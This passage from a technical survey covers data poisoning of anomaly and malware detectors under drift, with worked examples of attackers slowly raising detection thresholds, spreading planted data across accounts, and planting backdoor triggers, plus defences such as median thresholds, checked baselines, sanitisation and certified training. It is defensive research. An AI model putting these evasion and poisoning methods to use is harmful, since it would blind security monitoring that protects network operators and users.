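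These experiments show more about evasion than about the benefit of poisoning. At the largest limit on Bodmas, the changes evaded the unpoisoned classifier every time, so poisoning could not raise the success rate. At the smallest limit, 1,000 planted files raised success against the classifier from 78 to 86 per cent. Yang and colleagues assumed that all the files added at retraining came from the attacker. They did not test an attacker who floods the system with strange but harmless files to use up the analysts' 500 places.

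### What made detectors easy or hard to poison

PCA was fragile in the 2008 experiments but among the most robust detectors in the 2026 ones. These results are compatible because the experiments differed. Rubinstein and colleagues added variation along one chosen route, which is the kind of change that turns a principal component. Ozbek and colleagues added a mixture of attacks that pointed in many directions, and they set the threshold on clean data. A detector that tolerates accidental contamination may still fail against an attacker who knows its formula, so the 2026 ranking is a better guide to the risks of a badly labelled archive than to the risks of a deliberate attack.

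Accidental contamination did the most harm to detectors whose scores depend on a few nearby records. Detectors that pool the whole training set lost less performance, but they missed more attacks even without contamination. Autoencoders fell in between, though conclusions about them can depend heavily on the test, as the change between the two Kravchik studies shows.

The industrial attacks were easiest when the threshold was well above ordinary scores, because the attacker could then take larger steps. They became harder when each false reading had to be consistent with a longer stretch of other readings. Similarly, in the malware study, CADE's check on distance from typical files caught changes that the classifier accepted.

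The attacker's knowledge of the detector mattered in every setting, but to different degrees. The malware attacker did well with a tenth of the training data, whereas poisoning the industrial detector often failed when the attacker assumed the wrong training method or type of network. The planted readings also had to pass the current industrial detector before it would learn from them during an update. The planted files in the malware study were harmless and correctly labelled, so analysts had no reason to reject them.

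The poisoning budgets are difficult to compare because they measure different things: 10 per cent more traffic on some links, 1 per cent of an archive, and five sequences of false readings. None corresponds directly to the attacker's share in Kloft and Laskov's formula. An operator who wants to know how much poisoning a particular detector can withstand has to test that detector with its own update rule and threshold.

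## Telling poisoning from ordinary drift

A change detector can signal that data have changed, but the operator still has to decide whether to train on the new data or exclude them. If an attacker reproduces a change that could also have happened harmlessly, no test on the data stream alone can distinguish the attack from ordinary drift.

Suppose a detector monitors how much data a server uploads each night. The average starts at 100 gigabytes and rises by one gigabyte a night for twenty nights. The company's files may be growing, or an attacker may be padding the uploads so that a later theft of 15 gigabytes looks normal. The detector receives the same twenty numbers in both cases, so a test that raises an alarm nine times in ten when there is an attacker will do so just as often when there isn't. If one such rise in a hundred is an attack, the probability of an attack is still one in a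 hundred after the alarm.

If an attacker imitates ordinary drift imperfectly, a test can tell the two apart better than chance, but perhaps only slightly. The test's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between poisoned and ordinarily drifting streams, which is the largest difference between their probabilities of producing the same set of outcomes. If the distance is 0.1, a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless changes catches at most 15 per cent of attacks.

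Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, discuss a similar limit for disguised inputs. They use "data nullification", a term from Kantchelian and colleagues (2013), for attacks that imitate harmless records so closely that the two classes overlap. Retraining on the same features then doesn't help, and the defender has to collect new features. An operator facing poisoning likewise needs information that the stream doesn't contain.

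### Who supplied the data

A reliable record of who sent each event can help tell poisoning from ordinary drift. Suppose 100 accounts send 400 events each, with scores that have a standard deviation of 1, and the overall average rises by 0.02. If the change is spread evenly across accounts, each account's average rises by about 0.02, which is too little to notice. If one account causes all of it, that account's average rises by 2. The operator can find that account by recomputing the baseline with each account left out in turn.

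An attacker can defeat this check by spreading the planted data across many accounts. With 50 accounts, each average needs to rise by only 0.04, less than its standard error of 0.05. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) also notes that single planted records may be harder to detect when they come from several sources.

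A trusted source can also carry planted data. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on datasets copied from Wikipedia at regular intervals. The attacker edits a page just before the copy, so the community has no time to correct it. But a change that comes from one source may also be harmless, as when a single sensor breaks.

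### Where the change is heading

Kloft and Laskov proved that the fastest way to poison a centroid detector is to push its centre straight towards the event the attacker wants it to accept. An operator with a library of harmful examples can therefore measure the angle between the direction the centre has moved and the direction from its original position to each example. With 100 features, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.1 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.9 would be suspicious.

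The comparison works only if the library contains something close to the attacker's target. Matches can also arise by chance. With 1,000 examples in unrelated directions, the best cosine would still be about 0.3. Real drift isn't random either. For example, a new backup program may resemble data theft because both copy many files. An attacker can also hide the direction by moving the centre sideways as well as towards the target. At an angle of 45 degrees, the cosine falls to 0.71, and the centre has to travel about 41 per cent further to cover the same distance towards the target.

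### Change that follows the detector's own boundary

Sethi and Kantardzic argue that drift caused by an attacker depends on the classifier in use, because the attacker probes it before trying to evade it. They also say that such drift affects only malicious records and is always meant to make the classifier perform worse. Their account concerns evasion, and the claim about malicious records doesn't apply to poisoning. In the malware experiments by Yang, Lie and Papernot, for example, the attacker planted altered harmless files.

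The defender can use this dependence by keeping some useful features out of the classifier. In Sethi and Kantardzic's example, a legitimate record has the value 1 for two features and a malicious one has 0 for both. If the classifier uses both features, an attacker who probes it learns to send (1, 1), which is identical to a legitimate record. If it uses only the first, it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the attacker learns nothing about the second feature by probing.

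Their method, Predict-Detect, works as follows:

1. Rank the features by how well they separate the classes, and deal them out alternately to two models.
2. Use only the first model's predictions to answer users. Attackers can probe this model but not the second.
3. Track how often the two models disagree. Signal possible drift when the rate moves more than three standard deviations from its level in training.
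4. Ask people to label a batch of records, and retrain both models if accuracy has fallen significantly.

The test of Predict-Detect used four streams of 20,000 records, including phishing sites and mouse movements made by people and bots. The simulated attacker probed the classifier, discarded samples that seemed uncertain, and attacked halfway through each stream. Without updates, average accuracy was between 68.9 and 74.3 per cent. Predict-Detect found all four attacks, while a method that counts records in the classifier's uncertain region missed them all because the attacker avoided that region. When Predict-Detect reassigned the features after each attack, its accuracy was between 91.3 and 96.5 per cent with labels for 2.5 per cent of the records. A method that received every label reached between 93.8 and 97.7 per cent.

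However, the legitimate records in these streams never drifted, so the experiment shows that the method detects an attack but not how often it mistakes harmless change for one. A new application could also make the two models disagree, and labels that confirm a fall in accuracy don't reveal its cause. An attacker who can copy an entire genuine harmless record doesn't need to know which features matter. Reassigning the features also exposes some that were hidden, which a patient attacker could exploit over several rounds.

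The equivalent sign for an anomaly threshold is a cluster of scores just below it. With normally distributed scores and a threshold of 3, about 0.12 per cent of harmless events score between 2.8 and 3. An attacker who supplies 1 per cent of the data at a score of 2.9 makes that band about nine times as full. The operator could then lower the threshold to 2.7 without announcing it. Harmless events would stay near 2.9 and raise alarms, whereas an attacker tracking the threshold would move the planted events below 2.7. An attacker can avoid the cluster by spreading out the planted scores, but those scores then move the threshold less.

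### Trusted labels and false concepts

Having people examine and label events can show whether a new kind of event is harmful. Which events they label matters when harmful ones are rare. In one of Sethi and Kantardzic's simulations, about one record in ten was malicious and people could label 5 per cent of the records collected after a signal. With random selection, 8 per cent of the labelled records were malicious and the retrained system's F1 score was 0.65. When up to half of the selection came from records on which the two models disagreed, 48 per cent of the labelled records were malicious and the F1 score was 0.86.

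As in the malware study, correct labels don't expose planted records that are truly harmless. Korycki and Krawczyk also point out that planted records use up the experts' time, even if the experts recognise them, because they look new and therefore worth labelling.

Korycki and Krawczyk divide poisoning of data streams into two kinds. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker inserts separate corrupted records, such as ones with wrong labels or altered features. They say this can slow or exaggerate the system's adaptation to real drift but doesn't cause a false drift signal. In concept-based poisoning, the planted records form a consistent group that looks like a real new pattern. This can trigger a false drift signal, steer adaptation in the wrong direction, or prevent it. Filters for noise and outliers may remove isolated records but will miss such a group.

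Their detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to rebuild the records it receives, including their labels:

1. The network rebuilds each record in a batch of 25 to 100, and the detector averages the errors.
2. The detector fits a straight line to the average errors of recent batches to estimate their trend.
3. A Granger causality test checks whether the earlier trend helps to predict the next one. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift.
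4. The network learns from the batch, but with two protections. One reduces the influence of extreme records, and the other switches off inputs that look like noise.

The protections depend on Korycki and Krawczyk's assumption that real drift will become more and more common in the stream, while attacks will come and go and make up a small part of it. Slow poisoning breaks this assumption because the attacker keeps going. A small share of poisoned data can also be enough to shift a threshold based on the mean and standard deviation, as the earlier calculations show.

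They compared the detector with five others on twelve streams, including network intrusions and botnet traffic. They either randomly mislabelled 5 to 25 per cent of the records or inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 records each. They report that their detector preserved the classifier's accuracy best on every stream. Without its protections, it was only slightly better than the others. Reducing the influence of extreme records helped more against wrong labels, and switching off noisy inputs helped more against false concepts.

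The published scores are hard to interpret. The formula defines the score as the relative loss of accuracy under poisoning, so lower should be better, but the tables rank higher values as better. On the intrusion data with false concepts, the new detector scored 0.76 and the best rival 0.47. By the formula, the new detector would have lost more accuracy. The text reports that it lost less, so the values may be the share of accuracy retained.

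The score measures the classifier's accuracy, not how often the detector correctly identified a change as an attack or as real drift. The attacks were also random or generated in advance, and none were adapted to the new detector. An attacker who knew about the protections could plant less extreme records over a longer period.

### Retraining with and without the suspect batch

A more direct check is to fit one detector with the suspect batch and one without it, then compare their errors on trusted data. Suppose again that the threshold is the mean plus three standard deviations and that harmful scores centre on 4. The table compares a batch that reflects real drift with a poisoned one. The value before each arrow is for the detector fitted without the batch, and the value after it is for the detector fitted with the batch.

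| Suspect batch | Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless scores have risen by 0.5 | 3 → 3.5 | 0.62% → 0.135% | 16% → 31% |
| One event in ten is planted at 2.9 | 3 → 4.15 | 0.135% → almost 0 | 16% → 56% |

Retraining on either the drifted or the poisoned batch increases the miss rate, so an increase doesn't prove poisoning. After ordinary drift, the old detector raises too many false alarms on current harmless events and retraining corrects this, whereas in the poisoning case its false alarm rate was already right.

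The trusted harmless events must therefore be recent. If they came from before the drift, the measured false alarm rate would fall from 0.135 to 0.02 per cent after the first batch, which looks much like the effect of poisoning. The operator also needs trusted harmful examples to see the rise in misses.

An attacker can defeat the comparison by working slowly. If each batch raises the threshold by 0.02, the detector lets through only about 0.5 per cent more of the harmful examples after the first batch, so a set of 100 will often show no difference. After fifty batches the threshold reaches 4 and half the harmful examples pass. Comparing the current detector with one that leaves out all fifty batches would reveal this, but the difference between them would also include fifty batches' worth of real drift.

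A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker plants examples containing a pattern, called a trigger, so that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. The model's performance on other inputs may not change. Esfandiari and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and added a coloured patch to 0.01 per cent of the images. They chose those images at random again in each of 200 passes through the data, so the total share poisoned during training was higher. Accuracy on clean images was 93.35 per cent both with and without the poison, and the patch produced the attacker's answer 97.6 per cent of the time.

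### The conformal separability test

Esfandiari and colleagues' conformal separability test compares what the two models predict for a suspicious input. It uses the p-values of conformal calibration, with one p-value for each possible label. A low p-value means that the label fits the input poorly by the standard of the reference data. The test has four steps:

1. Train one model on data known to be clean and another on data that may contain poison.
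2. For the suspicious input, compute each label's p-value under both models.
3. Keep the lower of the two p-values for each label, then take the highest of these across all labels.
4. Flag the input if this number is no greater than a chosen limit ε.

Suppose the clean model gives "aeroplane" a p-value of 0.80 and "ship" 0.02, while the other model gives them 0.03 and 0.70. The lower p-value is 0.03 for "aeroplane" and 0.02 for "ship", and the test uses the larger of these, 0.03. With ε = 0.05, the test flags the image because no label is plausible under both models.

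The proof that this detects poisoning has two parts. The first bounds how often the test flags an ordinary input. If both datasets are exchangeable and independent of each other, the probability of a flag is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75 per cent for ε = 0.05. The independence condition is a problem because the theorem puts the same random test example in both datasets. But a simpler argument gives almost the same bound without assuming independence. Each model rejects the correct label with probability at most ε, so the probability that at least one rejects it is at most 2ε, or 10 per cent.

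According to the second part, an effective attack always triggers the test. This follows almost directly from the definition of "effective", which requires the clean model to reject the attacker's label and the poisoned model to reject every other label. "Effective" in the title is therefore narrower than it sounds, because the definition excludes an attack that makes the attacker's label the most likely one while another label stays plausible.

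The table shows some of the results with ε = 0.05, based on 500 clean and 500 poisoned test images for each collection.

| Images | Poisoned share of training data | Attack success | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Traffic signs | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.16% |
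| Traffic signs | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| Traffic signs | 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The test also worked against Witches' Brew, an attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen image by slightly altering other images and leaving their labels correct. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. With ε = 0.15, the test missed 9 per cent of poisoned cases and flagged 3 per cent of clean ones.

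These are good results for static images, but the assumptions fail in a drifting stream. Later data differ from earlier data, so the data are not exchangeable. The proof also requires a finite set of labels, and Esfandiari and colleagues exclude time series. In their patch experiments, the second training set was a copy of the first with poison added, so poison was the only systematic difference between the two models.

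Real drift would also cause differences between models trained on old and new data. Suppose only malware used a certain network port last year, and a legitimate backup program uses it now. A model trained on last year's data would classify the backup traffic as harmful, while one trained on current data would classify it as harmless. The test would flag the traffic even though nobody had poisoned the data. In a stream, the test can therefore show that the new data changed the answer, but not that an attacker was responsible.

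### Backdoors that arrive with the drift

Periodic retraining gives an attacker regular chances to insert a backdoor, because samples containing the trigger can pass as new behaviour. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test to distinguish these samples from actual new behaviour. The test assumes the worst case, in which the model already has a backdoor. The attacker has already added the trigger to harmless, correctly labelled training samples and now adds it to malware.

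The test replaces some of a sample's most important features with values from other samples and measures how much the model's output for "malware" changes. If the replacements damage the trigger, the backdoor stops working and the output should change sharply. The output for a new but harmless sample should change less.

Yudin and colleagues tested this on network traffic by replacing features with values from malware samples and measuring how much the model's output changed. They left one application out of the training data to stand in for drift. In one model, where that application was Gmail, replacing 100 features changed the output on average by about 225 per cent for samples with the trigger, 150 per cent for Gmail traffic, and 25 to 75 per cent for familiar traffic. Across eight poisoned models, the best limit for flagging a sample as having the trigger was between 140 and 160 per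 cent. A limit in that range could also flag much of the Gmail traffic, so the gap between averages doesn't guarantee a low error rate. On Android apps, where the replacement values came from harmless apps, the outputs also changed most for samples with the trigger, followed by unfamiliar malware. The researchers call the results preliminary.

They also tested tools that account for only one of the two explanations. DUBIOUS, an earlier tool for finding backdoor triggers, detected 96 per cent of poisoned traffic samples, but its overall error rate was 32 per cent, rising to 72 per cent on the unfamiliar Gmail traffic. CADE, the drift detector from the malware experiments described earlier, placed poisoned and drifting Android apps throughout the same space, so distance couldn't separate them.

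An attacker who knows about the noise test could spread the trigger over more features, so that replacing some of them doesn't disable it. Yudin and colleagues didn't test such an attacker.

### Which mistake costs more

An operator who mistakes drift for an attack freezes a detector that needs updating, while one who makes the opposite mistake trains the detector on the attacker's data. Whether to freeze or update the detector depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each mistake does.

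Suppose 10 of every 1,000 suspect batches contain poison, and a test catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 9 poisoned batches and 99 harmless ones, so about 92 per cent of the flagged batches are harmless. If training on a poisoned batch does 20 times as much harm as holding back a harmless one, accepting all the flagged batches does 180 units of harm and holding them does 99, so holding them is better even though most are harmless. If the ratio is only 5, accepting them does 45 units of harm and is the better choice. The two choices do equal harm when the ratio is 11.

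Holding a batch for a day while someone checks it usually does little harm, but holding every batch for months leaves the detector badly out of date. An attacker can also send suspicious data to make the operator stop updating, as with Kloft and Laskov's false alarm limit. Suspicion is therefore a better reason to delay an update briefly and check the data than to stop updating altogether.

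## Limiting how far and how fast a threshold can move

An operator who can't tell poisoning from drift can still limit how far either one moves the threshold. But each limit also makes the threshold adapt more slowly to harmless change.

### Medians instead of means

A threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations is easy to move because extreme scores pull on both quantities. The median depends only on how many scores lie on each side of it. The matching measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the scores' distances from their own median. For normally distributed scores, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, so the robust threshold is

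median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD.

Suppose that harmless scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that an attacker supplies 5 per cent of the accepted scores, all just below the threshold of 3. The refit then works out as follows:

1. Half of all scores have to lie below the median. Harmless scores make up only 95 per cent of the total, so the median moves up to their 52.6th percentile, which is 0.066.
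2. The MAD rises from 0.674 to 0.718, equivalent to a standard deviation of 1.065.
3. The new threshold is 0.066 + 3 × 1.065, or about 3.26.

The attacker can now plant scores just below 3.26, but this doesn't raise the threshold further. The planted scores were already in the upper half and far from the median, so raising them changes neither the median nor the MAD. The table compares this threshold with the mean-based one from the earlier calculations.

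| Attacker's share | Mean-based threshold settles at | Miss rate | Median-based threshold settles at | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.35 | 26% | 3.10 | 18% |
| 5% | 4.24 | 60% | 3.26 | 23% |
| 10% | No limit | Approaches 100% | 3.57 | 34% |
| 20% | No limit | Approaches 100% | 4.47 | 68% |
| 30% | No limit | Approaches 100% | 6.08 | 98% |

Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must control to move an estimate as far as they like. It is practically zero for the mean and standard deviation, since one extreme score is enough, and 50 per cent for the median and the MAD. The mean-based threshold in the table resists shares of up to 10 per cent only because the detector rejects scores above the current threshold. A detector can also become useless long before its threshold breaks down. At a 30 per cent share, the median-based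 threshold still has a limit, but the detector misses nearly everything.

On clean data, the median-based threshold varies by chance about 1.6 times as much as the mean-based one, so it needs about 2.5 times as many scores for the same precision. It can also flag legitimate events that are in the minority. If nightly backups make up 20 per cent of events and all score 5, the threshold settles at 4.47 and the detector flags every backup. The median-based threshold doesn't protect against an attacker who has poisoned the model that produces the scores, which is why Antidote, the hardened PCA detector described earlier, changed both the components and the threshold.

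### Comparing with a baseline that people have checked

Limiting how much each refit can raise the threshold does not limit the total rise. Suppose the software rejects any refit that raises the threshold by more than 2 per cent, and an attacker with enough data raises it by 2 per cent each time. A threshold that starts at 3 exceeds 4 after 15 refits and reaches 6 after 35, when the detector misses 98 per cent of harmful events.

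If the software instead compares each new threshold with the last one people checked, and rejects anything more than 10 per cent above it, the threshold cannot exceed 3.3. The miss rate then stays at or below 24 per cent however long the attack lasts. An operator can choose the limit by working back from the highest acceptable miss rate.

Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, a guide for operators of intrusion detectors, suggests an alert when key features of the baseline shift by more than 20 per cent. It separately recommends comparison with known-good baselines. The alert is of little use without that comparison, because two rises of 19 per cent, each measured against the previous threshold, would take the threshold from 3 to 4.25 without an alert and let 60 per cent of harmful events pass. The second rise would trigger the alert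 if it were measured against the checked threshold of 3.

Approval can bring the problem back, because each approved threshold becomes the new reference. Three approved rises of 10 per cent each take the threshold from 3 to 3.99. Reviewers therefore need to see how far the threshold has moved from the original baseline as well as from the last approved one.

A detector can also use a fixed reference to select the data for each update. In Kloft and Laskov's detector, the ball of acceptable points moves with its centre, so an attacker who controls a share v of the data can move the centre by v/(1 − v) radii. If the detector trains only on points within one radius of the original, checked centre, the attacker can move the centre by at most v radii. This restriction makes little difference for a 5 per cent share (0.050 radii instead of 0.053), but for a 90 per cent share it reduces the displacement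 from 9 radii to 0.9. However, it also prevents the detector from learning harmless behaviour that has moved outside the original ball.

*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) reports experiments comparing rolling and frozen references in systems where software agents delegate tasks to one another. As the agents' use of tools drifted, the anomaly score based on a rolling history peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 within 38 steps because the history had absorbed the drift. The score based on a frozen reference continued to measure change from the original behaviour.

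*Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) found the opposite problem in some detectors for industrial control systems. A fixed threshold flagged about 80 per cent of normal moments for four detectors that the study's diagnosis marked for updating. The average AUC, the probability that a moment during an attack scores higher than a normal one, was 0.751 with a fixed reference, 0.759 when every detector used guarded updates, and 0.809 when only the marked detectors did. Some detectors got worse when their reference moved, so neither fixing every reference nor updating every one suits all detectors. However, an operator would not have had the diagnosis when the recording began.

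A fixed reference must also be clean. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five defences that compare training data with a trusted set. All five failed when less than 1 per cent of the trusted set was poisoned, and one did worse than random guessing with a single poisoned image among 100. These defences sort images for training, so the results don't apply directly to thresholds, but they are a good reason to check a small reference set record by record.

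### Caps, delays and approvals

Capping how much each source contributes to an update directly reduces the attacker's share. Suppose 999 harmless accounts each supply 20 events per refit, and an attacker's single account supplies 2,000. The attacker's share is 9.1 per cent, which is enough to raise a mean-based threshold to about 10. If the refit uses at most 20 events per account, the share drops to 0.1 per cent and the threshold settles at 3.02. The attacker would then need 100 accounts to regain the original share.

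The cap therefore helps less when accounts are easier to create. It does little for network traffic whose senders can fake their addresses. It also underrepresents busy, legitimate sources. A backup server that produces a tenth of all events would have the same weight as one employee's laptop, so its ordinary behaviour might look rare.

Delaying updates gives people time to find a compromised machine before its data reach the baseline. With a two-week delay, an intrusion found on the tenth day has not yet affected the baseline. If nobody finds the intrusion, the threshold moves just as far, two weeks later. The delay also keeps the baseline two weeks out of date. If harmless scores rise by 0.01 standard deviations a day, the delay adds 0.14 standard deviations to their distance from the baseline, and false alarms rise from 1,350 to about 2,120 a day.

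Larger windows also buy time without changing the limit, at least for a simple average. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, analyse a running mean that moves a fraction η of the way towards each new point. Their attacker sees every update and supplies each point with probability ε. If planted points can lie at most one unit from the true mean, the expected displacement after t updates is at most

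ε(1 − (1 − η)^t).

When ε is 5 per cent, the limit is 0.05 for any η. The attacker gets halfway to that limit in about 690 updates if η is 0.001 and about 6,900 if η is 0.0001.

Bose and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each update of the mean and reported lower error under attack. This is hard to explain, because noise that averages zero doesn't cancel a steady push in one direction.

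Abstractions Lab recommends that an analyst approve any significant change in the baseline. How large a change counts as significant should depend on how much the threshold ordinarily varies. With 10,000 scores per refit, the standard error of a mean-based threshold is about 0.023. If analysts review every threshold more than 0.05 from the checked value, a daily refit schedule will produce about one review a month by chance alone. A limit of 0.1 will produce almost none. The looser limit is probably better, because an attacker who stays within it can raise the miss rate only from 16 to 18 per cent, and frequent pointless reviews would lead analysts to approve changes without looking.

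### Cleaning the data before training

All these limits accept that some poison gets in. Data sanitisation tries to remove it first. In 2008, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, proposed a method for network traffic that rests on the observation that most attacks are brief:

1. Split the training traffic into short slices, such as three hours each, and fit a small detector to each slice.
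2. Have every small detector vote on whether each packet looks abnormal.
3. Discard a packet if the share of "abnormal" votes exceeds a limit V.
4. Train the final detector on the packets that remain.

If a share p of the slices contains a particular attack, the small detectors trained on those slices accept it and the others vote against it. The method removes the attack if 1 − p is greater than V. With V = 0.35, an attack survives only if it appears in at least 65 per cent of slices.

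Cretu and colleagues tested training-data cleaning on 500 hours of traffic from three hosts. Without cleaning, a detector called Anagram caught none of the attack packets, because its training data contained the same kinds of attack. After cleaning, it caught all of them, but its false alarm rate rose from at most 0.07 per cent to between 0.10 and 0.34 per cent. A second detector, Payl, caught between 61 and 87 per cent of attack packets after cleaning, but on one host its false alarm rate rose from 0.8 to 6.6 per cent.

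The researchers then planted one type of attack packet in every slice, and Anagram's detection rate fell from 100 per cent to between 29 and 38 per cent. This weakness is serious here because slow poisoning is designed to persist.

Their remedy was for several sites to share models of the traffic each had rejected. An attack that saturates one site's traffic may be rare at another, which can then identify it. In tests with one poisoned site and two clean ones, this restored detection to 100 per cent. The fast version, which took under half a minute, multiplied false alarms by about two or more. A slower version avoided the increase but took up to 33 minutes. An attacker could still poison every site at once, and a dishonest site could get others to discard legitimate traffic.

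#### An attacker who knows the filter

Most filters are themselves anomaly detectors fitted to data that may contain poison, so they share the weakness of the detector they protect. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed how an attacker can exploit this by attacking classifiers protected by five filters. One removed points far from their nearest neighbours. The others used distance from the class average, distance along the line between the two class averages, the training error, and distance from the data's main directions of variation.

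Clustering poisoned points defeats the nearest-neighbour filter for the same reason that a few planted records misled the nearest-neighbour detector in the industrial tests. Filters based on averages are harder to shift with a small share of data. Koh and colleagues attacked these by searching for the most harmful points that satisfied the filter's limits.

With 3 per cent poison, the attacks raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3 to 24 per cent and of a film-review classifier from 12 to 29 per cent. Older attacks, designed without the filters in mind, all failed. A filter that stops a standard attack in a test may therefore fail against an attacker who has planned for it. The attacker in these tests knew the clean data, the training method and the test set, which few real attackers would.

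#### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Filters have mostly done poorly in recent tests. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested six defences against poisoned malware datasets. The filters among them removed the 5 per cent most suspicious files in each class. None of the six defences consistently stopped the attack, because the planted files were valid programs that resembled normal ones. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poison in language-model training data can survive filtering, and its tests include a defender who knows the exact method and target.

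Even discarding half the training data may not help. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) started with 10,000 training samples, 1 per cent of them poisoned, and removed the half with the highest training error. This removed 48 per cent of the poisoned samples, no better than removing half the data at random, and left the remaining data still about 1 per cent poisoned.

Filters can succeed when poison has a distinctive form. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) grouped recordings by similarity to find ones with an added sound, such as a clap or whistle. In most cases it removed over 98 per cent of the poison, and it never removed more than 8 per cent of the harmless recordings. But a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough for the attack to work, and in one test 54 remained after 99 per cent had been removed.

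#### What certificates guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the result. One common approach, described in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), splits the training data into separate parts and trains a model on each, so a planted record can mislead only one model. If 80 of 100 models flag an event, an attacker has to change 30 votes to force a tie, so the alarm is safe against 29 planted records. On a network with a million events a day, that is about 0.003 per cent of one day's data. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* included a version with five models, where even a unanimous vote is safe against only two planted files.

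Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, trained thousands of models on random samples of the data with added noise. They tested the method on telling handwritten ones from sevens when an attacker could slightly alter 2 per cent of the training images and also the test image. It guaranteed correct answers on over 45 per cent of the test images, whereas an earlier method gave no useful guarantee once more than 0.5 per cent of the training images were poisoned. This is progress, but a program that always answered "one" would be right about half the time, regardless of any poisoning. The proof also assumes that the attacker can only alter existing records, whereas an attacker targeting an update loop normally adds new ones.

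Solvers can find the exact worst-case attack only for tiny problems. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the attack, the whole training run and the final test as a single optimisation problem. With a linear model and 100 training points, a solver given an hour could find the provably worst attack only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certificates to text generation, including an AI agent's calls to software tools with 0.5 per cent of the training data poisoned.

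The certificates of Bose and colleagues are the closest match to the update loop because their attacker reacts to each update, but they cover only averages and linear classifiers. The defence for the classifiers is regularisation, which penalises large weights, and poorly chosen settings left the model vulnerable. Koh and colleagues had also warned that more regularisation can make a model easier to poison. For an operator who wants a guarantee for a threshold today, a simple formula with a provable limit is more useful than a certified neural network.

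### A slow detector beside a fast one

An operator can run two detectors on the same events, refitting one often and the other seldom or never, and track how often they disagree. In the worked example, suppose poisoning has raised the often-refitted detector's threshold to 3.1 while the other's is still 3. About 380 harmless events a day now score between the two thresholds, where there used to be none. The often-refitted detector's miss rate has risen by only about two percentage points, so the disagreement appears before most of the harm.

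Comparing the thresholds directly would show the same thing here. Counting disagreements is more useful when the detectors use different models, because their scores aren't on the same scale. The count can't identify the cause, because a harmless rise of half a standard deviation would produce nearly 4,900 disagreements a day if the fast detector had adapted and the slow one hadn't.

The slow detector must adapt more slowly than the attacker shifts the data. Otherwise, both detectors' rolling references follow the gradual change, as the sliding windows described earlier do. With windows of 7 and 90 days and a threshold that rises by 0.001 a day, the gap between the two detectors' thresholds stays at about 0.04. After two years the gap is no wider, but the fast detector has a threshold of 3.73 and misses 39 per cent of harmful events.

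Netdata's *extending anomaly detection training window* describes a monitoring product that scores data with older models as well as the newest one. If such a system raises an alarm only when every model agrees, an attacker can suppress alarms by poisoning just the newest model. Raising an alarm when any model flags an event lets the older models still detect the attack, but every out-of-date model adds false alarms.

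### Recovering once a threshold has moved

When an operator finds that poisoning has moved a threshold, the detector should keep running but stop updating. The operator then restores the last checked baseline and its threshold together, because a threshold of 3 can flag different data under a different model. This requires saved versions of both, which Abstractions Lab recommends keeping along with a record of where the training data came from. The restored version must predate the poisoning, which in a slow attack may have begun months before anyone noticed.

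Quarantining everything the detector accepted since that version is safer than deleting only the records that people recognise as poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that retraining from scratch fails if unidentified poison remains, because the new model learns it again. Repairing a trained model without retraining is not easy either. *MUBox* (2025) tested methods for making a model forget known poison and found that their success varied widely with the type of attack, even when the operator had identified all the poison. People can return quarantined data to the baseline in batches as they check it.

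Rolling back the threshold helps the detector catch future harmful events, but to find harmful events it has already missed, the operator has to re-score past traffic against the old baseline and threshold. Suppose the threshold stood at 4.24 for 30 days on the network in the worked example, which has ten harmful events and a million harmless ones a day. Re-scoring at a threshold of 3 would turn up about 130 harmful events that the detector missed, along with about 40,000 harmless ones. If harmless scores had also drifted upward by half a standard deviation since the old baseline, re-scoring would turn up about 184,000 harmless events.

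Analysts can start with the highest scores. About 28 of the 130 harmful events score above 4, along with only about 600 harmless ones. Analysts can also give early attention to events from the accounts or machines that supplied the planted data. This works only if the operator kept the original events or their features, because scores saved during the attack were calculated from the poisoned baseline. Another 48 or so harmful events from those 30 days score below 3, and the old threshold would have missed them too.

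## How to stress-test a threshold, before and after deployment

Caps, delays and fixed references limit a threshold's movement only if the software applies them correctly and the attacker stays within the assumptions behind them. A team can check both by attacking its own detector with every protection switched on.

Kloft and Laskov based their study of centroid detectors on a general method with four steps:

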